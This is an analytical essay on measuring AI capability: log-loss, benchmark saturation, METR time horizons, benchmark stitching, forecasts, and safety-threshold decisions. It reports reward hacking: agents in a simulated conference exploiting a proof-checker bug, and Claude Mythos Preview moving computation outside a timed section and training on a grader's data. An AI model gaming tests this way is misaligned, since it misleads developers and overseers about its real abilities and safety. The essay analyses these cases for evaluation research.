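At temperature 1, the model has the lowest possible log-loss but plays worse than the best of the three players. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model with the lowest possible log-loss never outplays its best source, if every player is equally likely to have faced each position. Such a model plays as well as the average of its sources, and the average can't be higher than the best of them. In this example, the model outplays the best player only when its probabilities no longer match how people play, which makes its log-loss worse. Lowering the temperature adds no knowledge to the model, but works like a majority vote among the players, removing mistakes that only a minority of them make.

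Zhang and colleagues trained separate 50-million-parameter models on Lichess games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The training data contained only the written moves and the result of each game, without a board or the rules. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish at three of its weaker settings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

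The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that the same relation does not hold between 1500 and 2000. This fits their data, in which stronger players' moves varied less in common positions. If most players make the same mistake, a majority vote repeats it. Zhang and colleagues say that their result is about removing errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could.

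Log-loss doesn't distinguish between the quite different levels at which one set of parameters can play. A developer would report the same log-loss for the model trained on players rated up to 1000 whether it then played like those players or several hundred rating points above them.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a version of Maia that takes the player's rating as an input. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake for the weakest players and the best move for the strongest. Then they trained simple classifiers to identify 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal state. The classifiers were about 96% accurate whatever rating the model was given, so the model still represented threats that it predicted a beginner would overlook.

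Jiao and colleagues also retrained only the model's final layer, which contains 8.2% of its parameters, to choose the best move. For ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. They had selected positions that the model could solve when predicting strong players, so the rise is weak evidence about chess positions in general. It does support Yudkowsky's comparison with the actress, because the model already had the knowledge needed to avoid the mistakes. The retrained version would presumably have a worse log-loss on beginners' games, since it no longer predicts their blunders.

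### Where loss and benchmark scores move together

Language models with lower loss have usually scored better on benchmarks. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared models' average scores in knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematical reasoning with their loss in bits per character. It found a nearly linear relationship, which it calls a universal principle. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions whether this extends to programming, because earlier work treated code as a kind of natural language even though code follows strict formal rules.

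Later work has made the relationship between loss and capabilities more precise. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews attempts to predict performance on particular tasks from model size and training data. These had mixed success, and one analysis found that as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably. Researchers such as Du and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to predict performance from the loss instead. The review highlights a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same training data and the same loss had the same capabilities, even when they differed in size, architecture and how they split text into tokens. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* reports a similar pattern in its own training runs. Benchmark results plotted against loss fell on one curve, even though the models differed in size and in the method used to stretch a limited supply of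 data.

The condition about training data matters a great deal because two models can reach the same average loss by being good at different things, such as organic chemistry and the names of footballers. Only training on the same text pushes them towards a similar mix of strengths. This would also explain the chess results, in which testing on human moves ranked the versions of Leela correctly but failed badly when comparing Leela with Maia.

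*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) cites evidence on the other side, from studies in which a lower training loss brought no gain on later tasks or even made the results worse. It also cites Liu and colleagues (2023), who proposed looking at the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the loss changes when the parameters change slightly. Such a measure is useful only if models with the same loss can perform differently on later tasks.

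Any of these findings is hard to extend above human level, because researchers established them by comparing loss with benchmark scores. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* used tests such as SQuAD, on which language models passed the published human scores years ago. To check whether the relationship between loss and scores continues for superhuman systems, researchers would need a benchmark that still separates those systems, and with such a benchmark they would have less need of log-loss.

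Log-loss is therefore most defensible for comparing variants of a model that one developer trained on the same data. The developer can reasonably prefer the variant with the lowest loss, even if all of them are superhuman at some tasks. Log-loss is much less reliable for comparing two companies' systems trained on different data.

### What reinforcement learning does to the measure

After training a system to predict text, developers now also train it with reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, a check or a rating determines the reward, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. The reward does not depend on whether a person would have written the same answer.

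On the chemistry forum where 70% of people are right, reinforcement learning might raise a model's probability for the right answer from 70% to 99%. The model would answer more accurately, but its log-loss on the posts would more than double. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, because it shifts probability towards the most common answer. But reinforcement learning can go further than a majority vote, because it may reward answers that no person in the data gave. Leela, for example, became superhuman by learning from its own games.

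A developer could measure log-loss before reinforcement learning, but the score would not reflect anything the system learns later. If the developer measures it afterwards, the system can score worse because it has improved. In a later review of Yudkowsky's essay, one reader called the abilities of a model trained only to predict human text an "academic" question by 2024, because developers were already using so many other kinds of training.

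If a system has stopped writing like people, a developer could briefly retrain a copy of the finished system on human text and measure the copy's log-loss. This could work because the system may retain information about how people write, much as Maia-2 retained information about threats while predicting blunders. The result would partly depend on how well the retraining worked, and better problem-solving would still lower the loss only in the parts of the text that depend on problem-solving.

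### When a system reasons before it answers

Many current systems write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Ordinary log-loss measures how well a system predicts without this reasoning, because the system has to assign probabilities to the next token immediately.

Genewein and colleagues observe that extra reasoning soon stops helping today's models, which limits how much log-loss measured without reasoning can miss. But it still misses the improvement when a system solves more problems by reasoning for longer, because the model is the same and so is its log-loss.

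In principle, a developer could let the system reason before each prediction. The probability of the next token is then an average over all the chains of reasoning that the system might have produced:

p(token | text) = Σ p(reasoning | text) · p(token | text, reasoning)

Nobody can add up all possible chains, so the developer has to sample some of them and estimate the average. Averaging the probabilities and then calculating the loss gives a different result from averaging the losses. Suppose the system is equally likely to produce either of two chains. With one, it finds the right factor of a large number and gives that factor a probability of 90%. With the other, it fails to find the factor and gives it a probability of 0.1%. The average probability is 45%, for a loss of 0.80 nats. If the developer instead calculates the loss for each chain and averages the losses, the result is 3.51 nats,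 which makes the system look much worse than it is.

The test also requires a lot of compute. If a system generates 16 samples of 1,000 reasoning tokens for each prediction, a test on a million tokens of text requires it to generate 16 billion tokens. Most of these would go toward predicting commas and common words, where reasoning helps little. Testing only the tokens where reasoning could help would make the amount of compute manageable, but someone would first have to choose those tokens.

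## What this does to trend lines and forecasts

Most forecasts of AI capability are made by plotting the measured ability of past systems against their release dates, fitting a line and extending it. A small error in the line's slope becomes a large error in the forecast within a few years. Genewein and colleagues warn that under exponential growth "uncertainty margins rapidly explode", so the median forecast may not help anyone make decisions.

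### Slowdowns and jumps that come from the tests

Suppose the best system scores 50% on some test, and the best system's ability then rises by one unit a year on the logistic scale. The scores over the next four years are 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, so the yearly gains are 23, 15, 7 and 3 points. A forecaster who extrapolates the scores would conclude that progress is stalling, although ability rises at the same rate throughout.

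Researchers then replace the test with one that is four units harder. The system that scored 98% on the old test gets 50% on the new one, and next year's system gets 73%. The yearly gain jumps from 3 points to 23, again with no change in the rate of progress.

Something like this happened with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history to genetics. Lee reports scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Scores rose by about 14 points a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4, then by about 2 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the practical maximum is around 93%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks and estimated that progress among the best systems almost doubled in speed from April 2024, whereas a chart of MMLU scores alone would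 suggest that progress had nearly stopped after 2023.

The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder successor to MMLU, rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. The percentages don't show whether this was a larger advance than the 42-point gain on MMLU between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

### The newest points matter most and are least certain

METR's time horizons do not flatten this way, but the estimates become less certain for the newest systems because most of the tasks are now too easy for them.

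These systems also have the most influence on an extrapolation. Suppose a forecaster measures five systems released at equal intervals, fits an ordinary least-squares line, and extends it two intervals past the last release. The forecast is a weighted sum of the five measurements, with weights of −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 from oldest to newest. If the newest measurement is one doubling too high, so is the forecast, whereas the same error in the middle measurement raises the forecast by only a fifth of a doubling.

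METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is 6.5 times the lower end, or 2.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is about 11 months of progress. If the true value is 8.5 hours, a forecaster who starts from 55 hours and uses the correct doubling time will date every later milestone about 11 months too early.

Estimates can also depend on single tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20 hours. At the same rate of progress, going from eight to 20 hours would take more than five months.

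A forecaster can give uncertain measurements less weight, but the trend line then depends more on older systems and takes longer to show a real change of pace. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of METR's measurements, argues that they show the trend over several years but not over shorter periods. For example, the uncertainty intervals for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, overlap substantially.

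### How much of the uncertainty comes from saturation

Some of this imprecision comes from a shortage of tasks at the right length, not from saturation. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best systems of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Those systems still failed many longer tasks, so they had not saturated the task set.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) makes it possible to separate the causes further. It recalculates the horizons under different assumptions, any of which a careful analyst might have chosen. The table shows what happens to the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6, originally about 12 hours, and to those of earlier systems:

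| Change in the analysis | Opus 4.6 | Earlier systems |
|---|---|---|
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours | Usually within 5–10% |
| Treat no task as longer than eight hours | 10–15% lower | Less affected |
| Correct for errors in the human times | About 7.6 hours, very uncertain | Little change before Opus 4.5 |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours | No substantial fall |

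In the last row, crediting a system with more successes oddly lowers its horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks make METR's fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Tasks much longer than the horizon would normally correct this, but METR had none over 30 hours.

Most of these choices matter little when a system fails many of the longer tasks. Near the limit of the task set, the same choices can change the result by a third or more. Saturation therefore adds uncertainty partly by making ordinary modelling decisions matter more. The private-task result is a partial exception, because Opus 4.6 did unusually well on a handful of public research tasks. METR takes the drop as an illustration of how much a few tasks can matter.

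Using only private tasks and correcting for errors in the human times lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 5 hours 20 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a year earlier, had a horizon of about an hour. Between the two systems, horizons doubled every 3.3 months if Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours, but every five months if it is 5 hours 20 minutes.

METR still considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. In a METR note (2026), one of the time-horizon method's main authors says that many readers overstate how precise the measurements are.

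### Why published doubling times differ

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports doubling times for different starting years and for two sets of tasks, the original 170 and the 228 that replaced them in January. The last two columns of this table follow from the doubling time:

| Systems included | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year | A 12-hour horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
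| From 2019 | Old | 196 days | 3.6 times | 160 hours |
| From 2023 | Old | 165 days | 4.6 times | 260 hours |
| From 2023 | New | 131 days | 6.9 times | 570 hours |
| From 2024 | Old | 109 days | 10 times | 1,250 hours |
| From 2024 | New | 89 days | 17 times | 3,500 hours |

After only two years, the forecasts range from about a month of full-time work to almost two years of it.

The starting year matters because a single line assumes a constant pace. If progress accelerated in 2024, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the 196-day figure averages a slow period and a fast one. The 89-day figure describes only the recent period, but it depends on fewer systems. A forecaster has to decide which period the future will resemble and can't determine that from these measurements.

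The new tasks made the trend line steeper by lowering the estimates for GPT-4 and raising those for recent systems. When METR combined its old estimates for the earliest models with new ones for later models, the doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days.

Other groups' estimates fall within this range. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months, or about 128 days, for METR's horizon at 80% success. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of AI Futures, a forecasting group, give 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

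The shortage of long tasks affects the 80% horizon less than the 50% horizon, but the 80% horizon depends more on the shape of the curve. METR found that reasonable alternative curves could raise the 80% horizon by up to 100% for recent systems, but lowered the 50% horizon by at most 35%.

Saturation explains little of the spread in METR's doubling times. The newest system in the January fits, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, well below the length of METR's longest tasks. The doubling times from those fits already differed by more than a factor of two because the fits used different years and tasks.

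Forecasters also have to choose the shape of the trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four shapes to METR's results up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. One is a straight line on METR's logarithmic scale, two curve upwards, and one levels off. All four fit past results almost equally well, but the curve that levels off almost never reaches a horizon of one month, while the other three eventually do. A METR researcher replied that results going back to 2019 would probably favour the straight line or a slight upward curve. The analyst who fitted the curves then refitted all four to the longer series and again found little difference.

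The same analysis shows that even a large error in measured ability can have a modest effect on a forecast date. An 80% horizon can be defined using tasks of average difficulty for their length or tasks drawn at random, some of which are unusually hard. The two definitions give horizons that differ by roughly a factor of ten. But if progress follows the upward curves, the choice of definition moves the average forecast for one very distant milestone, a 125-year horizon, only from about June 2030 to April 2031. At four months per doubling, a tenfold increase takes just over a year.

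Uncertainty about the shape of the curve is much more serious, because the shape can determine whether a milestone is reached at all. More precise measurements of past systems might not resolve this uncertainty, but tests that have not saturated would show sooner which curve the next systems follow.

### Joining many tests into one scale

Benchmark stitching is meant to avoid the ceiling of any single test. Suppose system A scores 50% on an old test, system B scores 95% on the old test and 20% on a new one, and system C scores 60% on the new test. A and C have no test in common, but each shares one with B. If both tests follow the logistic curve and spread systems out equally, B is 2.9 units above A and C is 1.8 units above B, so C is 4.7 units above A.

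Ho and colleagues do this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is the logistic function. This resembles an item response model with whole benchmarks in place of questions. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible combinations of model and benchmark, and they left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. A computer program finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores.

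The scale uses no human scores and has no fixed top, since a harder benchmark gets a higher D. This may be why Genewein and colleagues call stitching a sound framework for extrapolating capability, even though they expect comparison with people to become uninformative. Stitching still depends on people indirectly, because they wrote most of the benchmarks' answer keys.

The link between two tests is least reliable when it depends on a score near a test's ceiling. In the example, B is linked to A by its score of 95% on the old test. If B's true score were 93% or 97%, C's lead over A would be 4.4 or 5.3 units instead of 4.7. Mistakes in the old test's answer key could easily cause an error that large, and it would shift every later system by the same amount. C's lead over B would stay at 1.8, because it comes from the new test, where neither system scores near the top.

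At least one test has to remain unsaturated at the frontier. If two systems answered every question correctly on all 38 benchmarks, the best-fitting capability for both would be infinite. Ho and colleagues penalize large values in their fit, which would keep the estimates finite, but the penalty, rather than the evidence, would then determine the scores.

Ho and colleagues also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few systems do well on them yet. In late 2025 the hardest benchmarks, including FrontierMath Tier 4, still seemed well beyond the best models. Less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra had nearly a full score on FrontierMath Tier 4. Stitching therefore keeps a series of tests useful for longer than any single test, but researchers must keep adding harder tests with reliable answers.

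### What an index point means

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this method to continuously updated data and rescales the results into more convenient numbers. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-5 at 150 in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

Astra's score is 11% higher than GPT-5's, but that does not make it 11% more capable, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. In the original version, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. Choosing another benchmark would have changed the ratio between any two models' scores. They also set WinoGrande's α to 1, which fixed the size of a unit.

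Differences between scores are more meaningful than the scores themselves. Astra scores 17 points above GPT-5, which scores 24 points above GPT-4. By this measure, the later gain was about 70% as large as the earlier one but took less than half the time. Ho and colleagues also suggest using the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as a yardstick, though they admit that it doesn't show which tasks a system two such gaps ahead could do.

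The scale can also be converted into time horizons. The two measures agree fairly well (R² = 0.85), and each additional unit on the scale corresponds to a horizon about 40 times as long. The best systems improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which corresponds to a doubling time of about four months (3.4 to 5). The conversion is based on models that METR had already measured, so it can't confirm what the scale means beyond METR's longest tasks.

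The mix of benchmarks affects which developer leads. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without changing the questions.

Ho and colleagues tested whether such an index could detect a sudden acceleration by simulating models whose progress doubled in speed. Their method usually detected the change within two or three months. When progress had not accelerated, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. The simulation assumed that benchmarks kept getting harder at a steady rate, so it did not test what happens when new benchmarks fail to keep up.

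On the real data, the method detected a change in April 2024, with the growth rate rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The false-alarm rate makes this weak evidence by itself. But time horizons, which METR measures on different tasks, also seem to have begun growing faster in 2024.

### A forecast built on log-loss

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) uses log-loss instead of benchmark scores to forecast AI progress. Its method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, estimates how much computing power would be enough to train a model whose writing an expert can't distinguish from a human expert's. It assumes that such a model must be at least as competent as the people it imitates.

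The method relates log-loss to how much text a judge needs to tell that a machine wrote it. The part of the loss above the entropy floor, called the divergence, is the average evidence per token that a machine wrote the text. To be 90% sure, a judge who starts undecided needs evidence of 9 to 1, or ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats. The published Chinchilla formula implies a divergence of 0.25 nats per token for that model, so an ideal judge would need about nine tokens. Halving the divergence doubles that number, as Liu also explains in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*.

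Human judges need many more tokens than an ideal judge to tell a model's text from human text. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* used a median slowdown of 53, which would mean a human judge needs about 470 tokens to detect Chinchilla. To count as transformative, meaning able to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, a model would have to go undetected over something like a whole scientific paper, and Epoch put a typical paper at 5,600 tokens. The divergence would have to fall to about 0.021 nats for a judge with the same slowdown to need that many tokens.

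The scaling law then gives a computing requirement of roughly 8 million times what Chinchilla used with the published Chinchilla constants, or roughly 80,000 times with the 2024 refit, which has a higher entropy floor. A disagreement of 0.13 nats over the floor thus changes the answer by a factor of about 100. That factor equals two years of progress if effective computing power grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate.

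The assumptions about people matter even more. Epoch polled its staff on the size of the slowdown, and the middle 70% of the resulting distribution runs from about 10 to 290. Under the published constants, one end of that range requires about four billion times as much computing power as the other. Epoch's 80% range for the length over which a model must go undetected, 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, has a still larger effect. Barnett and Besiroglu described an experiment that could measure the slowdown, in which judges read text one word at a time until they are 90% sure who wrote it. Epoch still called the slowdown perhaps the most subjective parameter in its model.

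Epoch combined these requirements with projections of spending, hardware and algorithmic progress, and got a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with an 80% range from 2025 to 2084. An earlier version from May 2023 had a median of 2036. Since then, Epoch had raised its estimates of growth in spending and algorithmic progress, fixed a bug, and lowered the requirements because the method gives an upper limit on them. Epoch presents the output as an extrapolation of trends, not as its authors' overall view.

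Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, called the approach elegant but questioned several assumptions. The scaling law has four adjustable constants besides the floor, and it may not hold so far beyond the data. People may misread evidence, not just respond to it slowly, and judges who knew they were slow could correct for their slowness. Sempere wanted the paper to say more clearly that its forecast is an upper limit that applies only if the scaling laws continue to hold.

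Forecasters also rejected the model's result when it was based on their own inputs. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* took estimates from a forecasting tournament that closed in October 2022. With inputs from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75%. For the tournament's experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. Both groups evidently doubted some part of the argument other than their own inputs.

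Like any test of resemblance to human writing, the method can't measure performance above human level. It may help estimate when systems will reach that level, but not how quickly they would improve afterwards.

### What forecasters disagree about

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an idea of how useful better measurement could be. In April and May, the institute asked a panel when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. It set a high bar, requiring a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

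The range from 2039 to 2065 spans 26 years, far more than the 11 months of uncertainty about Claude Mythos Preview. Even a perfect measurement of today's systems would directly remove only a small part of that range. Better measurement of the pace of progress could remove more, because METR's fastest and slowest doubling times produce very different forecasts.

But the panel also seems to expect horizons to grow more slowly after 2026. When the survey began, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, although that is only 1.2 doublings beyond 3.4 hours. At that pace, each doubling would take more than two years, several times longer than in any of METR's fits. These medians come from separate questions, so they may not represent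 any one person's view. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028.

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was already close to the experts' forecast for the end of the year. A measurement that still works can therefore show within weeks that a forecast was too slow.

Forecasts of AI's economic effects depend less on measuring capability. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes such as growth and employment came more from different views of what a given level of AI would do to the economy than from different expectations about AI progress. Most of that disagreement would therefore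 remain even if the experts all agreed on how capable AI would be in 2030.

The scenarios may have contributed to that result. Even in the slow one, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Someone who expects much less has no scenario to choose, so the survey may understate disagreement about capability.

How soon companies can replace a department depends partly on whether test results carry over to real work. Lee notes that in real work, goals may change along the way and people may disagree about whether a job was done well, so a longer time horizon on self-contained tasks would not settle the question.

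Some forecasters have responded by adding other kinds of evidence. AI Futures originally used METR's time horizons to estimate when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI tools. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) also considers how much AI speeds up developers' work and how much revenue it earns. The forecast dates became only slightly earlier, but the group felt somewhat more confident in them. Neither new measure has a maximum score, although revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers adopt new tools.

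## What this does to AI development and safety decisions

Developers improve an AI system by trying many small changes and keeping those that seem to help, so they need a precise result soon after each change. If tests stop providing such results, AI progress could slow, stall or even degenerate. Genewein and colleagues warn about this "Evaluation Problem".

Progress could degenerate because systems strongly optimised for a score exploit its flaws. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let agents replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents reported the cheating and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating. Anyone who looked only at the number of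 accepted proofs would have thought the group was getting better at mathematics.

Open-ended goals such as scientific progress are harder to exhaust than a fixed list of questions, but Genewein and colleagues point out that feedback on them is sparse, which makes evaluation slow and progress noisy. For example, a developer can't wait three years for a drug trial to find out whether last week's change to the training data helped.

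### Choosing between two versions

Suppose a new version of a system is 0.2 logits (units on the logistic ability scale) better than the old one. Both versions answer 500 questions, and their errors are independent. If the old version gets about 50% right, the new one averages about 55% and scores higher 94% of the time. If the old version gets 98% right, the new one averages 98.4% and scores higher only 66% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss.

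One such mistake is cheap, but developers make this choice again and again. Suppose they try 100 changes, each of which raises or lowers ability by 0.2 units, and keep every change that scores higher than the original. If the effects simply add up, the total change in ability depends on how many of the 100 ideas were good:

| Changes that really help | Total effect, tested near 50% | Total effect, tested near 98% |
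|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | +8.9 units | +3.4 units |
| 33 of 100 | +5.5 units | +0.1 units |
| 10 of 100 | +0.9 units | −4.5 units |

Near 98%, progress slows if half the ideas are good, stalls if a third are, and reverses if only a tenth are. The developers would not see this in their records, because every change they kept had scored higher.

Developers could protect themselves by keeping only changes whose lead is statistically significant. In the last case, they would keep, on average, less than one helpful change and less than one harmful one, so the system would stop getting worse but wouldn't improve. To choose correctly 94% of the time when scores are near 98%, they would need about 7,000 questions.

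Real developers can do better than this example suggests by comparing two versions question by question, using several tests and repeating each run. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports SWE-bench results averaged over 25 trials. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the random variation in a system's score, but it doesn't add harder questions to the test.

### Why progress continued while public tests filled up

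Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, slightly below the 80.9% of its predecessor, Opus 4.5. A developer with no other test might have rejected the new model. But scores rose from 37.6% to 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, from 66.3% to 72.7% on OSWorld, which tests everyday computer use, and from 26.9% to 34.9% on OpenRCA, which tests finding the causes of software failures. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview's gains were above the previous trend.

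This is good evidence against the idea that progress stops soon after the best-known tests saturate. It is weaker evidence against the warning from Genewein and colleagues, which is about a time when comparison with people no longer measures general ability. In 2025 and 2026, whenever some tests stopped separating the leading systems, others still did. Nobody knows how much faster progress would have been with better tests.

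Some progress also requires few choices and no new ideas. A developer with more computing power can improve a system by training a larger model on more data.

Developers can also write private tests for any subject, including those that need human graders. Anthropic has an internal finance test of about 50 tasks taken from analysts' work, and it wrote harder tests of its safeguards because the old ones were nearing saturation. But models saturate private tests too. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's own automated tests of AI research ability, and the company expected to stop using them.

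Rewards that a machine can check last longer when the score has no maximum. A program can time how fast a piece of code runs, and there is always room for it to run faster until it reaches the limits of the hardware. Anthropic stopped reporting research tasks scored between 0 and 1 because they no longer separated recent models, but it kept several tasks with open-ended scores:

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
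|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up the training of a small language model (average) | 16.5 times | 34 times | 51.9 times |
| Training a four-legged robot to move (highest score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Speeding up low-level code (best result) | 252 times | 190 times | 399 times |

Such scores can still be noisy. In the third row, Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, but it reached 427 times with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work).

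Mythos Preview also found two ways to cheat that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In the language-model task, it moved the computation outside the timed part of the program. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's data and trained its model on them. Anthropic excluded the invalid runs and had people check every top-scoring run. Automated tests can therefore score AI systems, but people still have to check that the scores measure what they are meant to measure, and this may become the slow step when systems are superhuman.

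Machine-checked rewards also favour some abilities over others. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as very strong on tasks that are well defined and easy to verify. In a survey, Anthropic staff listed the model's weaknesses, including taste, understanding the organisation's priorities and managing ambiguous week-long tasks. No program can easily score these. This pattern is consistent with ability growing fastest where a reliable signal exists, though such tasks may be harder for other reasons.

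### The signal that AlphaZero learned from

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, shows how far a system can go when nobody has to judge its work. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. Its neural network looks at a position and produces a probability p for each legal move, together with an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. These give it a better set of move probabilities, π, than the network produced on its own. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is 1, 0 or −1. Training then reduces

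loss = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p

along with a small penalty on large parameters. The first term teaches the network to foresee who will win. The second teaches it to prefer immediately the moves that it previously found only by searching.

The second term is a log-loss for predicting the moves chosen by the network's own search rather than human moves. When the network improves, the search that uses it usually improves too, and so does the target, whereas a model trained to predict human games has a fixed target.

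The signal also stays informative because AlphaZero plays against itself, so its opponent is always equally strong. Each position in each game gives the network something to learn from, and DeepMind's computers played 44 million chess games in nine hours of training.

Results against an equal opponent don't show whether a system is improving. AlphaZero scores about 50% against a copy of itself whether it is a beginner or the strongest player in the world, so DeepMind had to play it against other programs to find out how strong it was.

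In AlphaGo Zero, a new network replaced the old one only if it won more than 55% of 400 games between them. The later program AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continuously. So developers may not need to test every update if the training signal is good enough. They still need a test to choose between designs, such as two kinds of neural network.

Self-play is the hardest of these explanations to extend to general ability. It needs rules that determine the result easily and correctly, and a game that computers can play millions of times. Programming and formal proofs nearly meet these requirements, as long as the tests and proof checkers have no exploitable bugs. Medical advice, government policy and most scientific research do not, and getting better at chess through self-play does not make a system better at any of them.

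### What a safety threshold needs from a test

Developers also use tests to decide how closely to guard a system. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes. When a system reaches a threshold, the developer has to add safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such promises "if-then commitments". OpenAI's framework has levels called "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind's sets "alert thresholds" on early-warning tests. Of 12 published policies that METR compared, nine set capability thresholds and eight state conditions for halting development.

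To show that a system is below a threshold, a developer can use a task that any system above the threshold could do. If the system fails despite a fair attempt to get its best performance, the developer can rule out the danger. If the system passes, the developer has learned much less, because the dangerous activity may require many other abilities. A saturated test therefore removes a reason for thinking the system is safe, but doesn't show that it is dangerous.

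A test can stop being useful for ruling out danger long before scores reach the maximum. On one set of research tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.612 out of 1. Anthropic would have felt confident ruling out the danger threshold if the score had been below 0.6. A later model, Mythos Preview, scored 0.65. The test could still rank the two models, but it could no longer show that either was below the threshold.

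*International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in 2025 several developers said new models had triggered early-warning alerts, or said they could not rule out that further tests would show the models had crossed a threshold. Developers in this position can add the safeguards as a precaution or look for other evidence.

### From research tasks to staff surveys

Anthropic assessed whether Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold of fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Because most of the automated tests were saturated, it relied primarily on a survey of 16 technical staff, who said whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months if the company improved its tools. METR's outside assessment, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, also identifies this survey as the main basis for the decision.

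At first, 11 of the 16 said that replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely". Each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, so the company reported the result as none out of 16. The follow-up may well have corrected misunderstandings. But Anthropic does not mention questioning the other 11 in the same way, so it could have missed people who said "unlikely" because they had too hard a threshold in mind.

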